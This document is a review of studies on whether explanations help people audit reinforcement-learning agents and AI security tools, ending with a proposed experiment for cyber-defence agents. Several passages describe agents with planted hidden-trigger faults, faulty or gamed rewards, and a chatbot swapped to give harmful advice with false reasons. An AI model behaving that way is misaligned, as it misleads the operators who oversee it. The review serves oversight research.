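In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Through a Causal Lens*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) let people ask why an agent playing a simplified version of StarCraft II had or had not taken an action. The explanation for not building barracks, for example, was that the agent needed more supply depots to destroy more enemy units and buildings. The explanations came from a graph of causes and effects that the researchers drew by hand, with the strength of each link learned during training.

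In one experiment, 120 people in four groups each predicted an agent's next action in eight new clips of a game. People given causal explanations were right 68% of the time, compared with 53% for people who had only watched the game. The difference is a little over one extra correct prediction per person. A simpler explanation, which named the variable an action was likely to increase, barely helped.

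The causal group also rated its explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the simpler ones, but its trust in the agent was not significantly higher. Madumal and colleagues suggest that people may need more interaction before they trust the agent, or that the agent may not have been a trustworthy player. If it was not, participants were right not to trust it more.

Operators could use "why not?" questions, since they often want to know why a defender chose Restore instead of the milder Remove. But someone would have to draw the causal graph for the network, and the StarCraft agent had only four actions and nine variables. Participants also did slightly worse on behaviour they had not seen before, which a new attack is likely to produce.

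### Choosing the better agent

Huber, Weitz and colleagues tested summaries and saliency maps together in *Local and Global Explanations of Agent Behavior*. They trained three Pac-Man agents with different rewards and showed 133 people, split into four groups, five short clips of each agent. Two groups saw clips selected by a version of *HIGHLIGHTS*, and the other two saw random clips. In each pair, one group also saw saliency maps on the video.

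Without saliency maps, people chose the better agent in 70% of comparisons after watching selected clips and in 54% after watching random clips. Guessing would give 50%. Selected clips also helped people identify which objects mattered most to each agent. Adding saliency maps made no significant difference to either task.

Most participants did not mention the maps when they justified their answers. In pilot tests, some people misread the maps of agents that had not yet learned what was important. These agents' attention was spread widely, which people took to mean that they were considering more information. An operator could make the same mistake with a chart of SHAP values and approve a poorly trained defender because it seemed thorough.

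*GANterfactual-RL* (2023) tested a new method for generating counterfactual images, which show how a game screen would have to change for the agent to act differently. The 81 participants tried to name the object that mattered most to each of three Pac-Man agents. They scored an average of 0.8 out of 3 without counterfactuals and 1.65 with the new method. The images did not help them choose which agent would score more points or survive longer.

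The researchers attribute this to a lack of knowledge about the game. People often assume that an agent that survives longer will score more, but an aggressive agent can earn more by eating ghosts. Understanding what an agent is trying to do is therefore not enough to judge whether it is doing the right thing.

### Finding a flawed agent

*Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning* (Olson, Khanna and colleagues, 2021) gave people a task closer to an auditor's. The researchers trained two agents to play Space Invaders and hid one agent's own ship from it. Sixty participants watched a video of each agent and tried to identify the faulty one. The participants then studied 20 counterfactual images, saw a chart of their answers and tried again.

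| Source of the counterfactual images | Found the faulty agent before | Found it after | Named the fault after |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neural network generated them | 57% | 90% | 60% |
| The researchers retrieved similar moments from past games | 63% | 47% | 17% |

Nobody had named the fault correctly from the video alone, but 60% did with the generated images, which therefore helped a great deal. Those people could have told a developer what to repair. The fall from 63% to 47% with retrieved images could be due to chance, but there is no sign that these images helped people find the faulty agent. Everyone in both groups still called the explanations useful, so a security team that relied on a satisfaction survey would have approved both methods.

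The experiment had no control group that watched more videos without counterfactuals for the same amount of time, so part of the improvement may come from practice or from the chart. Participants also knew that exactly one of the two agents was faulty, whereas an auditor does not know whether a defender has a fault.

The generated images worked even though most of them were inaccurate. *GANterfactual-RL* later tested Olson and colleagues' method on the same two agents and found that the images led the agent to take the intended action only 17% or 18% of the time. The retrieved images showed real moments when the agent had taken the other action, but they often differed from the original screen in many irrelevant ways. In the images generated for the faulty agent, its ship never moved, which made the fault visible. An unfaithful explanation can therefore reveal a particular fault, but it is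 not a reliable way to find others.

CAGE 2 allows a more reliable version of this test because each host has only nine valid combinations of activity and access. A developer can show the defender each of the nine in turn for one server, leave the rest of the observation unchanged, and see which ones lead to Restore. If none do across a wide range of situations, the defender is probably ignoring that server.

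### Identifying an agent's goal

Towers and colleagues trained four Pac-Man agents with different goals: to eat dots, to eat energy pills and ghosts, to survive, or to lose a life as quickly as possible. They showed 100 people a game screen with an explanation of the agent's behaviour and asked which goal it was pursuing. Each participant answered four questions with each of four explanations. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time.

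| Explanation | Correct goal | Rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar moment in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| Forecast of rewards over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| Sentence stating the next action | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People rated the sentence almost as highly as the video, although their answers based on it were barely better than guessing. They gave the lowest rating to the reward forecast, which produced the second-best results. Confidence was also a poor guide to accuracy, as participants using the sentence were right only 21% of the time when they marked their answer "very confident".

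The agent that tried to lose a life resembles a defender with a faulty reward. With the reward forecast, people identified this agent about half the time, because it was the only one whose forecast included negative rewards, but they did little better than guessing on the other three. With saliency maps, people most often said it was trying to eat dots, so many auditors in their place would have mistaken a self-destructive agent for a normal one.

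Every group in the experiment received an explanation. The best explanation was a video of the agent playing, so ordinary footage might have worked just as well.

### Recent experiments with planted mistakes

Several experiments from 2025 have tasks that are closer to a security review. In *Towards Balancing Preference and Performance through Adaptive Personalized Explainability* (2025), a driving adviser suggests a direction at each junction and explains why. About 30% of the time, it suggests the opposite of the best direction and gives a flawed explanation. Participants therefore have to decide whether to accept the advice, which is necessary for measuring reliance. But the adviser is a route planner that was not trained by reinforcement learning, the researchers wrote the explanations by hand, and participants practised spotting the incorrect ones in advance. Reviewers who expect 30%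 of suggestions to be bad will probably also be more suspicious than those who expect 2%.

*Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) tests whether people can find what triggers a hidden fault in an agent. The agent drives a simulated car normally until a certain event occurs, then tries to hit other cars. Participants look for the trigger either by searching for situations they describe or by watching a *HIGHLIGHTS* summary. A cyber-defence agent could have a similar fault, working well until an attacker reaches one particular server, and an auditor who suspected that server could search directly for situations involving it. Eight people used the search tool and five watched summaries, so only a very large difference between the groups would be convincing. All were graduate students who had taken a course in AI or machine learning.

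*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models* (2025) tests whether people can identify, after a failure, which features of an agent's surroundings caused the unwanted action. The researchers measure accuracy separately from satisfaction, trust and mental effort. One hypothesis is that explanations will increase trust in the agent, which would be a doubtful benefit when the agent has just failed. The task also doesn't test whether people can notice a bad decision before anyone calls it a failure, which is the step that matters most to an operator.

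An agent's explanation can be wrong even when its action is right. In *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025), 29 people predicted an agent's next move, first without an explanation and then with one, and said whether the explanation contained any hallucinations (invented details). The researchers distinguished the hallucinations people thought they saw from those actually present. An experiment on a language-model defender would need the same distinction, because a fluent explanation citing a nonexistent alert could persuade an operator to approve an unnecessary Restore action.

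### Why the results conflict

The results for saliency maps seem inconsistent. Anderson and colleagues found a small improvement, Huber and colleagues found no significant improvement, and Towers and colleagues found results slightly below guessing. Much of the difference comes from the tasks. A saliency map shows which inputs affect an action, so it may help people describe what an agent responds to, but it gives little information about the agent's goal. Huber and colleagues also found a slight improvement in written descriptions, about as uncertain as Anderson and colleagues' result for saliency.

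The studies also presented the maps differently. Anderson and colleagues used still images of 14 situations they had chosen themselves, with a separate map for each property, such as an object's health. Huber and colleagues put the maps on moving video, and people found them hard to follow. They also argue that the choice of situations matters a lot, since maps helped people describe an agent only when the clips were well chosen.

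Counterfactual images helped people find a faulty agent in Space Invaders but did not help them choose between agents in Pac-Man. The Space Invaders fault was a single missing object, and the images made this visible. The Pac-Man agents had no such fault, and choosing between them required knowing which strategy scores more. An explanation therefore seems most useful when it shows the fault itself and the person already knows what correct behaviour looks like.

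### What carries over to network defence

Security staff know their subject far better than most of these participants knew the games. This could remove the obstacle in the Pac-Man study, because an operator doesn't need an explanation to know that an intruder on an important server is dangerous. But in Huber and colleagues' experiment, people who had studied AI seemed to benefit more from saliency maps than others, though the comparison included only 17 such people. Operators may be more like the participants who hadn't studied AI, and so benefit less from the maps.

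Expert intuition can also be wrong. In some of Anderson and colleagues' situations, the agent made a choice that most people found surprising, and all four groups predicted it less often than they would have by guessing. An operator might similarly overturn a sound but surprising decision, such as leaving an infected user machine alone to protect a server. Experiments therefore need to include surprising good decisions as well as obvious bad ones, or participants will score well by rejecting anything unusual.

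In Pac-Man and Space Invaders, a viewer can see the whole board and often tell whether a move was a mistake. A cyber defence operator doesn't have a complete view of the network, so researchers have to score both the operator's verdict and the defending agent's decision against the evidence available at the time. Participants should also be able to ask for more evidence, as operators can in practice.

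The opponents in the games did not try to deceive the reviewer. *xSRL* (2024) partly addresses this problem with an agent that has to reach a target while an adversary interferes. Participants watch the agent fail under attack and succeed after a repair, then say whether a particular action was meant to reach the goal, avoid danger or respond to the attack. An intruder on a network could go further and trigger false alerts on a healthy server. The defender might then restore the server, and a perfectly faithful explanation would give the false alerts as the reason. To catch the mistake, the operator would have to doubt the alerts themselves, which none of these game experiments required.

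## Experiments with security analysts and operators

No published experiment appears to have asked people to audit a reinforcement-learning defender with and without explanations. A few studies gave people such a defender, or forecasts from a similar model, but no decisions to check. Others asked people to check decisions made by a classifier or a language model. These studies still show how people respond when an AI system is wrong. In the largest randomised trial, analysts who saw an AI agent's verdicts were more accurate overall but missed more of the threats the agent had missed.

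### Studies closest to a learned defender

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme has built displays that explain reinforcement-learning defenders to security analysts. The displays replay an attack step by step and use Shapley values and reward decomposition to show why the defender acted. *Can We Trust Autonomous Cyber Defence for Military Systems?* (Revell, 2023) reports that "anecdotal and user-based evaluations" showed a need for explanations to be accompanied by context and recommended remedies, but it does not give the number of participants or an error rate. Revell also warns evaluators to judge the agent and the explanation separately, since people may dislike a clear explanation because it reveals a poor decision.

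Blakely, Billings and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*, tested a prototype defence agent with six teams in Tallinn, giving it to three chosen at random. They measured system uptime and collected the teams' own reports. The study did not test an explanation of the agent. With only six teams, the three that received the agent would also take the top three places one time in 20 even if it had no effect.

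*Simulated Cyber Analyst for Network Vulnerability Assessment* (Wang, Karpurapu and Holder, 2022) describes a testbed for studying how explanations affect teams of people and AI. Its simulated junior analyst learns from invented reports of past attacks, then advises a human planner on a network's weaknesses and recommends a course of action. The analyst does not defend the network itself.

*Bounded Reasoning* (Aref, Wei and Mandayam, October 2026) reports an experiment with human defenders. Eighty online workers from software and IT services each protected a six-node cloud network for 40 rounds against an attacker trained by deep Q-learning. In every round, the worker chose one node to defend while the attacker chose one to attack. All the workers saw the payoffs and the result of each round. Half also saw forecasts of the attack, taken from the model that an automated reinforcement-learning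 defender used. The forecasts did not include a recommended action.

Workers with forecasts protected 85.9% of the data by value, compared with 85.3% for workers without them. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from −0.6 to 1.9 percentage points, so the forecasts may have helped slightly or not at all. The attacker could take only one node per round, which kept every score near the top of the scale. The workers also chose which version of the game to play, so the two groups may have differed from the start.

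The group with forecasts finished in 378 seconds on average, compared with 460 for the other group. Aref and colleagues suggest that the forecasts may have helped people focus, or that people may have followed them without much thought. Their experiment included no deliberately false forecasts, but they suggest using some occasionally to test this, because people who simply follow a forecast will do worse when it is wrong.

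In both groups, people were about 21 percentage points more likely to defend the same node again after a success than after a failure. An auditor with the same habit might object to a sound decision because a similar one had recently turned out badly.

### A randomised trial of phishing triage

A phishing email tries to trick its reader into revealing a password or opening a harmful file. Employees report suspicious emails, and analysts sort the real threats from the harmless messages. In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025), a Microsoft employee, tested an agent that Microsoft sells to help with this sorting. The agent uses language models to label each email as malicious or not and to write a short reason for the label.

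The trial included 167 security analysts from outside the company. Of these, 44 had less than a year of experience and 58 had more than three years. Each analyst judged 25 real emails in one of three randomly assigned groups:

- The control group (52 people) saw the emails in random order and had no help from AI.
- The "aware" group (56 people) saw the emails that the agent had flagged first. They also saw its verdicts and could open its reasons. Bono told them that about 80% of its malicious verdicts and 95% of its harmless verdicts were correct.
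- The "blind" group (59 people) saw the emails in the same order as the aware group but did not know that an AI agent had sorted them.

The agent had made no mistakes on the 93 emails in the collection, so Bono created some. To make the agent appear to miss a threat, Bono changed its verdict on a malicious email and replaced the agent's reason with one written for a similar harmless email. For example, a fake Microsoft 365 message received the reason the agent had given for a genuine one. Each set of 25 emails contained one threat marked as harmless and one harmless email marked as a threat.

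The agent was therefore wrong on 8% of the emails, about as often as in practice, according to Microsoft's own measurements on larger samples. Threats made up 20% of the emails, compared with 12% in the original collection.

| Email and agent's verdict | Analyst's answer | Control | Aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, correctly flagged | Malicious (right) | 82% | 88% |
| Harmless, correctly cleared | Harmless (right) | 65% | 86% |
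| Harmless, wrongly flagged | Malicious (wrong) | 48% | 54% |
| Malicious, wrongly cleared | Harmless (wrong) | 17% | 46% |

Only the differences in the second and fourth rows are statistically significant. Weighting each row by its number of emails gives an overall accuracy of about 68% for the control group and 83% for the aware group. But analysts in the aware group were almost three times as likely to miss a threat that the agent had cleared. The hypothetical review of 1,000 decisions had the same pattern.

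Signal detection theory suggests why. For the 20 emails that the agent had cleared, the group averages give a d′, which measures how well analysts told malicious emails from benign ones, of about 1.3 without the agent and 1.2 with it. Analysts with the agent were much more reluctant to call these emails malicious, but no better at telling which ones were. They followed the agent less closely when it raised an alarm, and Bono found no significant increase in the share of false alarms that they accepted.

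The paper mainly reports that, with the agent's help, analysts found 6.5 times as many threats per minute and their F1 score rose by 77%. F1 combines the share of flagged emails that are threats with the share of threats found. Both results assume that the agent makes no mistakes and that analysts never see the emails it clears. With the more realistic error rate, F1 rose by 48%. Analysts and the agent together found 70% of threats, compared with 79% for analysts alone, although this difference could be due to chance.

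The paper gives the time per email in seconds, but the figures add up only if they are in minutes. Aware analysts spent 2.8 minutes on each malicious email and 1.8 on each harmless one, or 50 minutes on the whole set. The control group spent 1.9 minutes on each malicious email and 2.4 on each harmless one, or about 57 minutes in total. The difference in total time is not significant, but the aware group spent a larger share of its time on malicious emails. The analysts were under some pressure because their pay depended on both speed and accuracy.

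Bono recommends that analysts skip the emails that the agent clears, because analysts usually agree with the agent. However, the aware group caught 54% of the threats among those emails. Reviewing the 20 cleared emails took about 36 minutes and caught half a threat on average, or one threat for every 67 minutes of work, which some security teams would gladly spend. The equivalent policy for a network defender would be to review its Restore actions but never the turns on which it chose Sleep, so an auditor would not see intruders that the agent ignored.

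### What the aware and blind groups compare

The aware and blind groups saw the emails in the same order, so comparing the groups removes the effect of sorting. Bono attributes 13% to 22% of the gain in threats found per minute to what the aware group knew about the agent, and the rest to the shorter list of emails.

That share does not measure the value of explanations, because the aware group received the verdicts, the reasons and the accuracy figures together, and any one of them could account for the whole difference. An analyst who sees "not malicious" and knows that such verdicts are correct 95% of the time has a strong reason to agree without reading anything else. The agent's reason was in a separate text file, and Bono does not report how many analysts opened it.

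The figures for missed threats are even harder to interpret, because they compare the aware group with the control group, which also saw the emails in a different order. An aware analyst reached the wrongly cleared email only after finishing all the flagged ones, and may have been less alert by then. To isolate the effect of the reasons, the trial would need a fourth group with the same order, verdicts and accuracy figures but no reasons.

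### Dashboard and chat explanations for drone alerts

*Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection* (Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues, August 2026) describes an experiment with a group that received no explanations. The team trained an XGBoost classifier to recognise attacks on drones from network traffic and flight data. The classifier labels attacks but does not respond to them.

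The 57 participants all had experience with AI or machine learning, but the researchers did not require them to be security analysts or drone operators. They were divided evenly into three groups. One group saw only the classifier's prediction. Another used a dashboard with SHAP values, counterfactuals, charts of how each input affects the prediction, and a tool for changing the inputs. The third could ask a language model questions about the same evidence.

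Each person checked 20 alerts, 14 of which the classifier had labelled correctly. Nguyen and colleagues chose the alerts so that the classifier's confidence was sometimes high when it was wrong and low when it was right, so people could not rely on its confidence. They recorded each person's decision before and after the person used the interface.

| Measure | No explanation | Dashboard | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
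| Agreed with the classifier | 74% | 86% | 89% |
| Switched to correct advice | 35% | 50% | 48% |
| Kept a correct judgement when the classifier was wrong | 57% | 29% | 11% |
| Correct decisions | 62% | 74% | 71% |

Both kinds of explanation raised accuracy, but the chat group scored barely above the 70% that a person would have scored by accepting every classifier verdict. Participants in that group also almost always gave up a correct judgement when the classifier disagreed, which is clear over-reliance.

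Nguyen and colleagues do not report the share of wrong verdicts that people rejected, but the averages allow a rough estimate. If people could only accept or reject each verdict, they rejected about 30% of wrong verdicts without explanations, 30% with the dashboard and 20% with the chat. They rejected 24% of correct verdicts without explanations and 7% with either interface. On this estimate, the gain in accuracy came entirely from accepting more correct verdicts.

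The share of correct judgements that people kept fell from 57% to 29%. This is compatible with the estimate for the dashboard if some people noticed a wrong verdict only after reading the explanation, while others dropped a correct objection because of it.

Some of the reported p-values need caution. For switching to correct advice, the paper reports p = 0.004, although the group averages are close and people within each group varied widely. With 57 participants, such data would not normally give so low a p-value. The analysis may have treated several decisions by the same person as independent. The drop in how often participants kept correct judgements is still large enough to be convincing.

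People rated the chat slightly more useful than the dashboard (4.10 versus 3.90 out of 5) and trusted the two about equally. A buyer going by user ratings would probably pick the chat, even though it led to more over-reliance. The classifier was wrong on 30% of the alerts, much more often than most security teams would tolerate.

### SHAP and LIME in front of analysts

The drone dashboard combined SHAP with three other tools. *A Human-Grounded Evaluation of SHAP for Alert Processing* (Weerts, van Ipenburg and Pechenizkiy, 2019) tested SHAP on its own. In the study, 159 people with basic knowledge of explainable machine learning judged whether a classifier's alerts were correct, with and without SHAP values. The values influenced how people reasoned, but performance did not differ significantly. The classifier's confidence score remained a leading source of evidence.

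This experiment measured whether people could recognise a false alarm, but not whether they would notice a missed threat, because they saw only cases that the classifier had flagged. The importance of the confidence score also affects the design of later experiments. If only the group with explanations sees how confident a defender is, a better result in that group may come from that score alone.

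In *You Know Why, but Still Rely*, Roch, Sievers and colleagues (2026) studied 139 people with cybersecurity knowledge who used AI advice to decide which internet domains to block. Those who saw explanations reported lower trust in the AI. Their workload did not increase, but their performance did not improve. Comments from participants suggest that they applied their own criteria, and that learning the AI's criteria made some cases seem more ambiguous.

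Lower trust would be useful if it led people to reject more of the bad advice, but an overall score cannot show whether it did.

Analysts may also misread the output. *SoK* (2022), a review of explainable machine learning in computer security, applied LIME to records of network connections. For almost all the records, LIME gave every input a very low weight. An analyst could easily conclude that none of the inputs mattered, or that all similar connections deserved the same label. The review instead interprets the low weights as a sign that LIME had little confidence in the prediction. SHAP output looks much the same but has to be read differently, so an experiment with untrained participants may measure their knowledge of the method more than the value of the explanation.

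Other studies of SHAP and LIME provide weaker evidence than their titles suggest. *Human-Centered Explainable AI for Security Enhancement* (2026) presents an intrusion detector with SHAP explanations and reports the opinions of 15 people, but leaves measuring how people rely on the detector to future work. *Enhancing cybersecurity with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) uses SHAP and LIME to guide changes to an intrusion detector's alerts. Its "analyst" is a set of fixed rules that adjusts the alert threshold, and no person took part. Any fall in false alarms would show that the rules worked, but not that an analyst could have found the errors.

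### Four explanation designs for a security copilot

A security copilot is an AI assistant that helps analysts investigate alerts. *Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2025) compared four designs for explaining a copilot's recommendations. The copilot used a GPT language model with a fixed template. The 24 participants were 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students with a background in IT security. Each classified 16 alerts, four with each design, as real threats, harmless anomalies or false positives.

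The designs were a confidence bar, a written reason of two or three sentences, a counterfactual (what would have changed the recommendation), and a combined version that showed the confidence bar first and a reason on request.

| | Confidence | Written reason | Counterfactual | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 65% | 71% | 78% | 82% |
| Seconds per alert | 18.4 | 16.7 | 21.2 | 19.1 |
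| Workload, out of 100 | 37.5 | 42.1 | 58.3 | 49.6 |
| Trust, out of 100 | 54.2 | 62.7 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
| Changed their first answer | 12% | 18% | 19% | 23% |

The combined and counterfactual designs led to significantly more correct answers than the other two. Written reasons were the quickest to use, but novices sometimes accepted them uncritically. Participants spent about 20 seconds on each alert, a pace at least as fast as an operator would face.

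No group worked without explanations, so the study cannot show whether any of the designs is better than no explanation. Rajhans also does not state how often the copilot was wrong. If it was right on 90% of the alerts, a participant who copied it every time would have beaten the average for every design, and the best design might have scored highest only because it persuaded participants to follow the copilot more often.

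Rajhans calls the 23% for the combined design "justified" reversals, but the study counted every change of mind, whether or not it corrected a mistake. Rajhans also calls the trust score a measure of calibration, meaning that people trust the copilot as much as it deserves, but the scale records only how much they trust it. To measure calibration, researchers would have to compare that trust with the copilot's actual accuracy.

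### Bad advice that comes with a reason

Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025), in *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, recorded whether people followed harmful advice from a chatbot. They recruited 15 people who knew Windows, excluding security professionals. Each person set up a work laptop in five steps with advice from a version of the language model Llama 3.2 trained to give sound advice. After the third step, the researchers secretly replaced it with a version trained to give harmful advice.

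The harmful version, for example, recommended passwords of three or four characters and falsely claimed that modern practice no longer requires long ones. Eight people followed all the bad advice, four followed some of it and three followed none. Bad advice made up 40% of the steps, far more than in a useful product, but nobody had warned the participants to expect it.

Participants distrusted the harmful chatbot in 17 of the 28 cases for which the researchers classified their trust, but some followed its instructions anyway. One person, who had no experience of configuring a firewall, followed the chatbot's firewall advice despite reporting "little confidence" in it. Measuring trust alone would have wrongly suggested that this person was safe.

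An operator could be in the same position when a defender proposes an action that seems wrong. Doubt is useful only if the operator can act on it, such as by inspecting the server before approving a Restore.

The false reasons may have added to the harm. People tended to trust the bad advice to run several antivirus programs at once, because its justification agreed with what they already believed. However, Lit and colleagues could not measure how much the reasons contributed, because no group received the same advice without them.

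### An experiment for learned defenders

In a direct test, security analysts would review the actions a CAGE 2 defender proposes before they take effect. For each action, the analyst would see the current and earlier alerts, then approve or object. The actions should come from separate moments in many episodes so that everyone reviews the same decisions, since an objection in a running episode would change what followed. Each analyst should see the decisions in a different random order, because a recent mistake may affect the next judgement.

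The bad decisions used in an experiment should come from the defender's own policy. If researchers replaced a Restore action with a decoy after the policy had chosen, no explanation of the decoy could be faithful, because the policy did not choose it. Researchers could instead train one defender with no penalty for losing a particular server, so that it learned to ignore intruders there, and train another to restore servers after only a scan. Independent experts should confirm that each bad decision was bad given the evidence available at the time. The experiment should also include some sound but surprising decisions.

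Each analyst would review 120 decisions, six of them bad, without knowing how many bad ones to expect. Mistakes would be rarer (5%) than in the phishing trial (8%), the drone study (30%) or the chatbot study (40%).

Analysts should have one minute for each decision, which is realistic for their work. *Too Much to Trust?* (2025) cites evidence that security teams receive an average of 3,832 alerts a day and ignore 62% of them. If three analysts were on duty around the clock and tried to read every alert, they would have about 68 seconds for each. If the analyst does not respond within the minute, the defender's action should go ahead. The whole task would take two one-hour sessions.

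Researchers would assign analysts at random to three groups:

- The no-explanation group sees the alerts, the proposed action and the probability that the policy gave it.
- The faithful-explanation group also sees why the defender preferred this action to the next best one, for example as Shapley values for the difference between their scores.
- The misleading-explanation group sees the same kind of chart. It is accurate for good decisions, but for the six bad ones it highlights real alerts that make the action look reasonable.

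Every group sees the probability, so the probability cannot explain a difference between groups. The group given misleading explanations shows whether people check an explanation against the evidence. If analysts caught fewer bad decisions with misleading explanations than with none, a plausible-looking explanation would be a risk in itself. If faithful explanations also reduced the number caught, simply seeing a chart would probably be reassuring people.

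The main result would be the share of bad decisions that each group caught. Suppose that analysts catch 50% without explanations, and that researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 65%. The number of people needed in each group is

n = (z₁ + z₂)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)² × [1 + (m − 1)ρ] / m

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two shares, 0.50 and 0.65, and m = 6 is the number of bad decisions each person reviews. For a significance level of 2.5%, z₁ is 2.24. The level is half the usual 5% because the experiment has two main comparisons, each between an explanation group and the group without explanations. For the 80% chance of detection, z₂ is 0.84.

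The last term accounts for some people being better reviewers than others, so six decisions by one person provide less information than six decisions by different people. The correlation ρ measures how alike one person's results are. If ρ is 0.2, the formula gives 68 people per group, or 204 in total, which is not many more than the 167 in the phishing trial. Detecting a smaller rise, from 50% to 60%, would take 156 people per group.

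The researchers should also report the share of good decisions that each group overturned, and decide in advance how many needless objections they would accept for each extra mistake caught. Any test of reliance should take place in a separate session after the main task, because analysts who record a judgement before seeing the defender's choice could become more alert than they would be at work.

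The value of ρ is a guess until someone runs a pilot. If it were 0.4, detecting the rise to 65% would take 101 people per group.

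## Evidence from security operations and expert interviews

Many organisations already let software respond to attacks without human approval. Rice and colleagues point to playbooks, fixed rules that isolate or wipe a machine when an alert matches a known pattern. As of November 2026, they knew of no learned equivalent in production. One obstacle is that nobody can train an agent against live intrusions on a working network. Operators therefore have no long-term experience of working with learned defenders, so evidence about their use in practice has to come from test networks, experts' expectations and security staff who use a different kind of AI agent.

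### Defenders on real test networks

The UK's Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence programme (ARCD) took learned defenders beyond simulation. Dstl, the Ministry of Defence's research laboratory, funded it for four years, until March 2025. Frazer-Nash, the consultancy that led work on the defenders, reports in its *ARCD Track 1 Newsletter* that the programme awarded more than 100 research tasks worth over £20 million in total. The programme's long-term aim was "Full Auto" cyber defence.

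The company Exalens built one of the defenders to provide an initial response to attacks at sites without security staff. Researchers tested it by carrying out real attacks on a physical network of sensors, servers, laptops and a small robot. The attacker planted a remote-control channel, scanned for other machines and tried to guess login passwords. At each stage, the defender blocked the connections involved without waiting for a person. The researchers judged all three responses suitable and comparable to those of a human defender. These three examples cannot show how often it would block harmless traffic.

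Exalens and Frazer-Nash later installed this agent on one of Dstl's drone systems, and the first field trials showed that it could be connected. Another team was working to deploy a group of cooperating defenders on a replica of the system that manages a Royal Navy ship's machinery.

These trials are a clear step beyond CybORG, but they do not contradict Rice and colleagues, because they all used test systems. As of 2024, the programme's trained defenders had protected networks of at most about 20 machines. The first exercise against human attackers had not yet taken place when the newsletter appeared. The newsletter's examples of tools that military units might soon use were a generator of realistic user traffic, a simulated attacker and software for understanding a network, none of which is an agent that responds to attacks.

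ARCD also tested alternatives to reinforcement learning. In one simulation, a team of language-model agents averaged −125.4 points, compared with −273 for a reinforcement-learning defender. However, the language models' actions were often unpredictable or inappropriate, which the researchers considered a serious limitation for high-risk use.

### What users made of the explanation dashboard

Revell's account of ARCD's explanation displays, described earlier, gave little detail about what users thought of them, but Frazer-Nash gives more. Over five months, the engineering firm BMT and the AI company Mind Foundry built a demonstrator for security incident handlers and their managers. Besides the step-by-step replay, it let users review the whole attack afterwards. The project grew well beyond its original scope because, to explain why the defenders had acted, the display also had to show what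 they had done, when, where and how.

Participants could use this context to work out why the defenders had acted, but they struggled with negative SHAP scores and wanted a higher-level explanation. An operator who saw a negative number beside a server could easily think the server was safe, when the number meant that this input had counted against the action.

Participants also reacted more positively when the highlighted inputs matched their own idea of what should influence the response. Explanations may therefore fail to expose mistakes that fit an operator's beliefs. For example, an operator who believes that every scan means an intrusion would welcome a chart that highlights the scan and would let the needless Restore go ahead.

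The explanations mattered more to participants when they disagreed with the defenders' actions. Auditors most need an explanation in these cases, but a persuasive one can also do the most harm, as in the drone experiment, where explanations led people to drop correct objections. Frazer-Nash does not report the number of participants or how many bad decisions they caught, so the feedback cannot show whether the explanations did more to help participants catch bad decisions or to talk them out of correct objections.

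The team concluded that explanations should suit the user's role, relate to the mission and arrive in time to be useful. It also found explanations "invaluable" to developers for debugging. In a separate ARCD project, Decision Lab built a tool that identified agents whose average reward rose during training even though they were not learning to complete their task.

To provide the higher-level explanation that users wanted, Cambridge Consultants trained a second neural network to translate the defender's internal activity into a short statement, for example that the defender had changed a machine's access rules because it suspected a flood of hostile traffic. This did not reduce the defender's performance. An operator would find such a statement much easier to read than a chart, but someone still has to check that it matches what the defender computed, because a separate network produces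 it.

### What experts asked for

*Autonomous Cyber Defence* (Lohn, Knack and colleagues, 2023) examined what organisations would need before they could use a learned defender. For this joint project of Georgetown University's CSET and the Turing Institute's CETaS, the researchers interviewed 23 people from government, universities, defence research, companies and international law in Britain, the United States and Australia.

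According to the American edition, published by CSET, the researchers chose interviewees with direct experience of the policy debate or the research, along with legal and ethics experts. They worked from a common set of questions but followed up other topics as they arose, and they kept the answers anonymous. They collected data from November 2022 to January 2023. At that time, Lohn and colleagues found no autonomous cyber defence system in operational use.

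Three of the resulting requirements bear directly on explanation:

- Auditability means that the system archives its decisions, its actions and its reasons, so that people can review them even if it acted too fast for anyone to follow.
- Observability means that operators have enough current information about the network and the system's performance to supervise it.
- Directability means that operators can redirect the system or stop it.

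The experts also wanted defenders that resist theft and tampering, cope with new threats and work on networks that differ from the one used in training.

A system can log exactly what a neural network received and what score it gave each action, but reasons are harder to log because they come from a method such as SHAP and share its weaknesses. An auditor should therefore receive the observations and scores as well as the stated reasons. For directability, an operator who tells a defender to stop needs confirmation that it has stopped, because orders can fail silently, as they did in CAGE 4.

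The wish for control conflicts with the main reason for having such a defender, which is speed. Lohn and colleagues point out that an agent loses this advantage if it waits for approval at every step. They add that even human defenders rarely have full authority to act alone. They propose levels of autonomy, like those regulators and engineers have set for self-driving vehicles, based on how complex an action is and how much harm a mistake would do. Most of the people they consulted saw partial autonomy as a necessary stage on the way to full autonomy.

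Interviews like these are a good way to find out what specialists think they need. But a hand-picked group of 23 cannot show how common a view is among security staff. The experts also had no operational system to use, so they were describing what they expected to want, and they were not asked to find a bad decision in a log. Their answers are a reason to build auditable defenders, but they are not evidence that the logs would help auditors find more mistakes.

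### An AI companion in a working security centre

A field study published in September 2026 comes closer to daily work. In *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026) built an AI "companion" for the security operations centre of a large university. It uses a general-purpose language model to look up evidence about an alert and draft a report. Unlike a reinforcement-learning defender, it cannot block a connection or restore a machine, because its tools are read-only. An analyst decides what to do and closes the ticket, the centre's record of the alert.

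Two of the researchers worked as analysts at the centre during the 14-month study. Six other analysts, all with at least six months' experience there, used the companion voluntarily during the last four months. The researchers examined 108 tickets from these six analysts, and three people handled 100 of them.

| Analyst | Tickets | Median time with the companion | Analyst's own estimate without it |
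|---|---|---|---|
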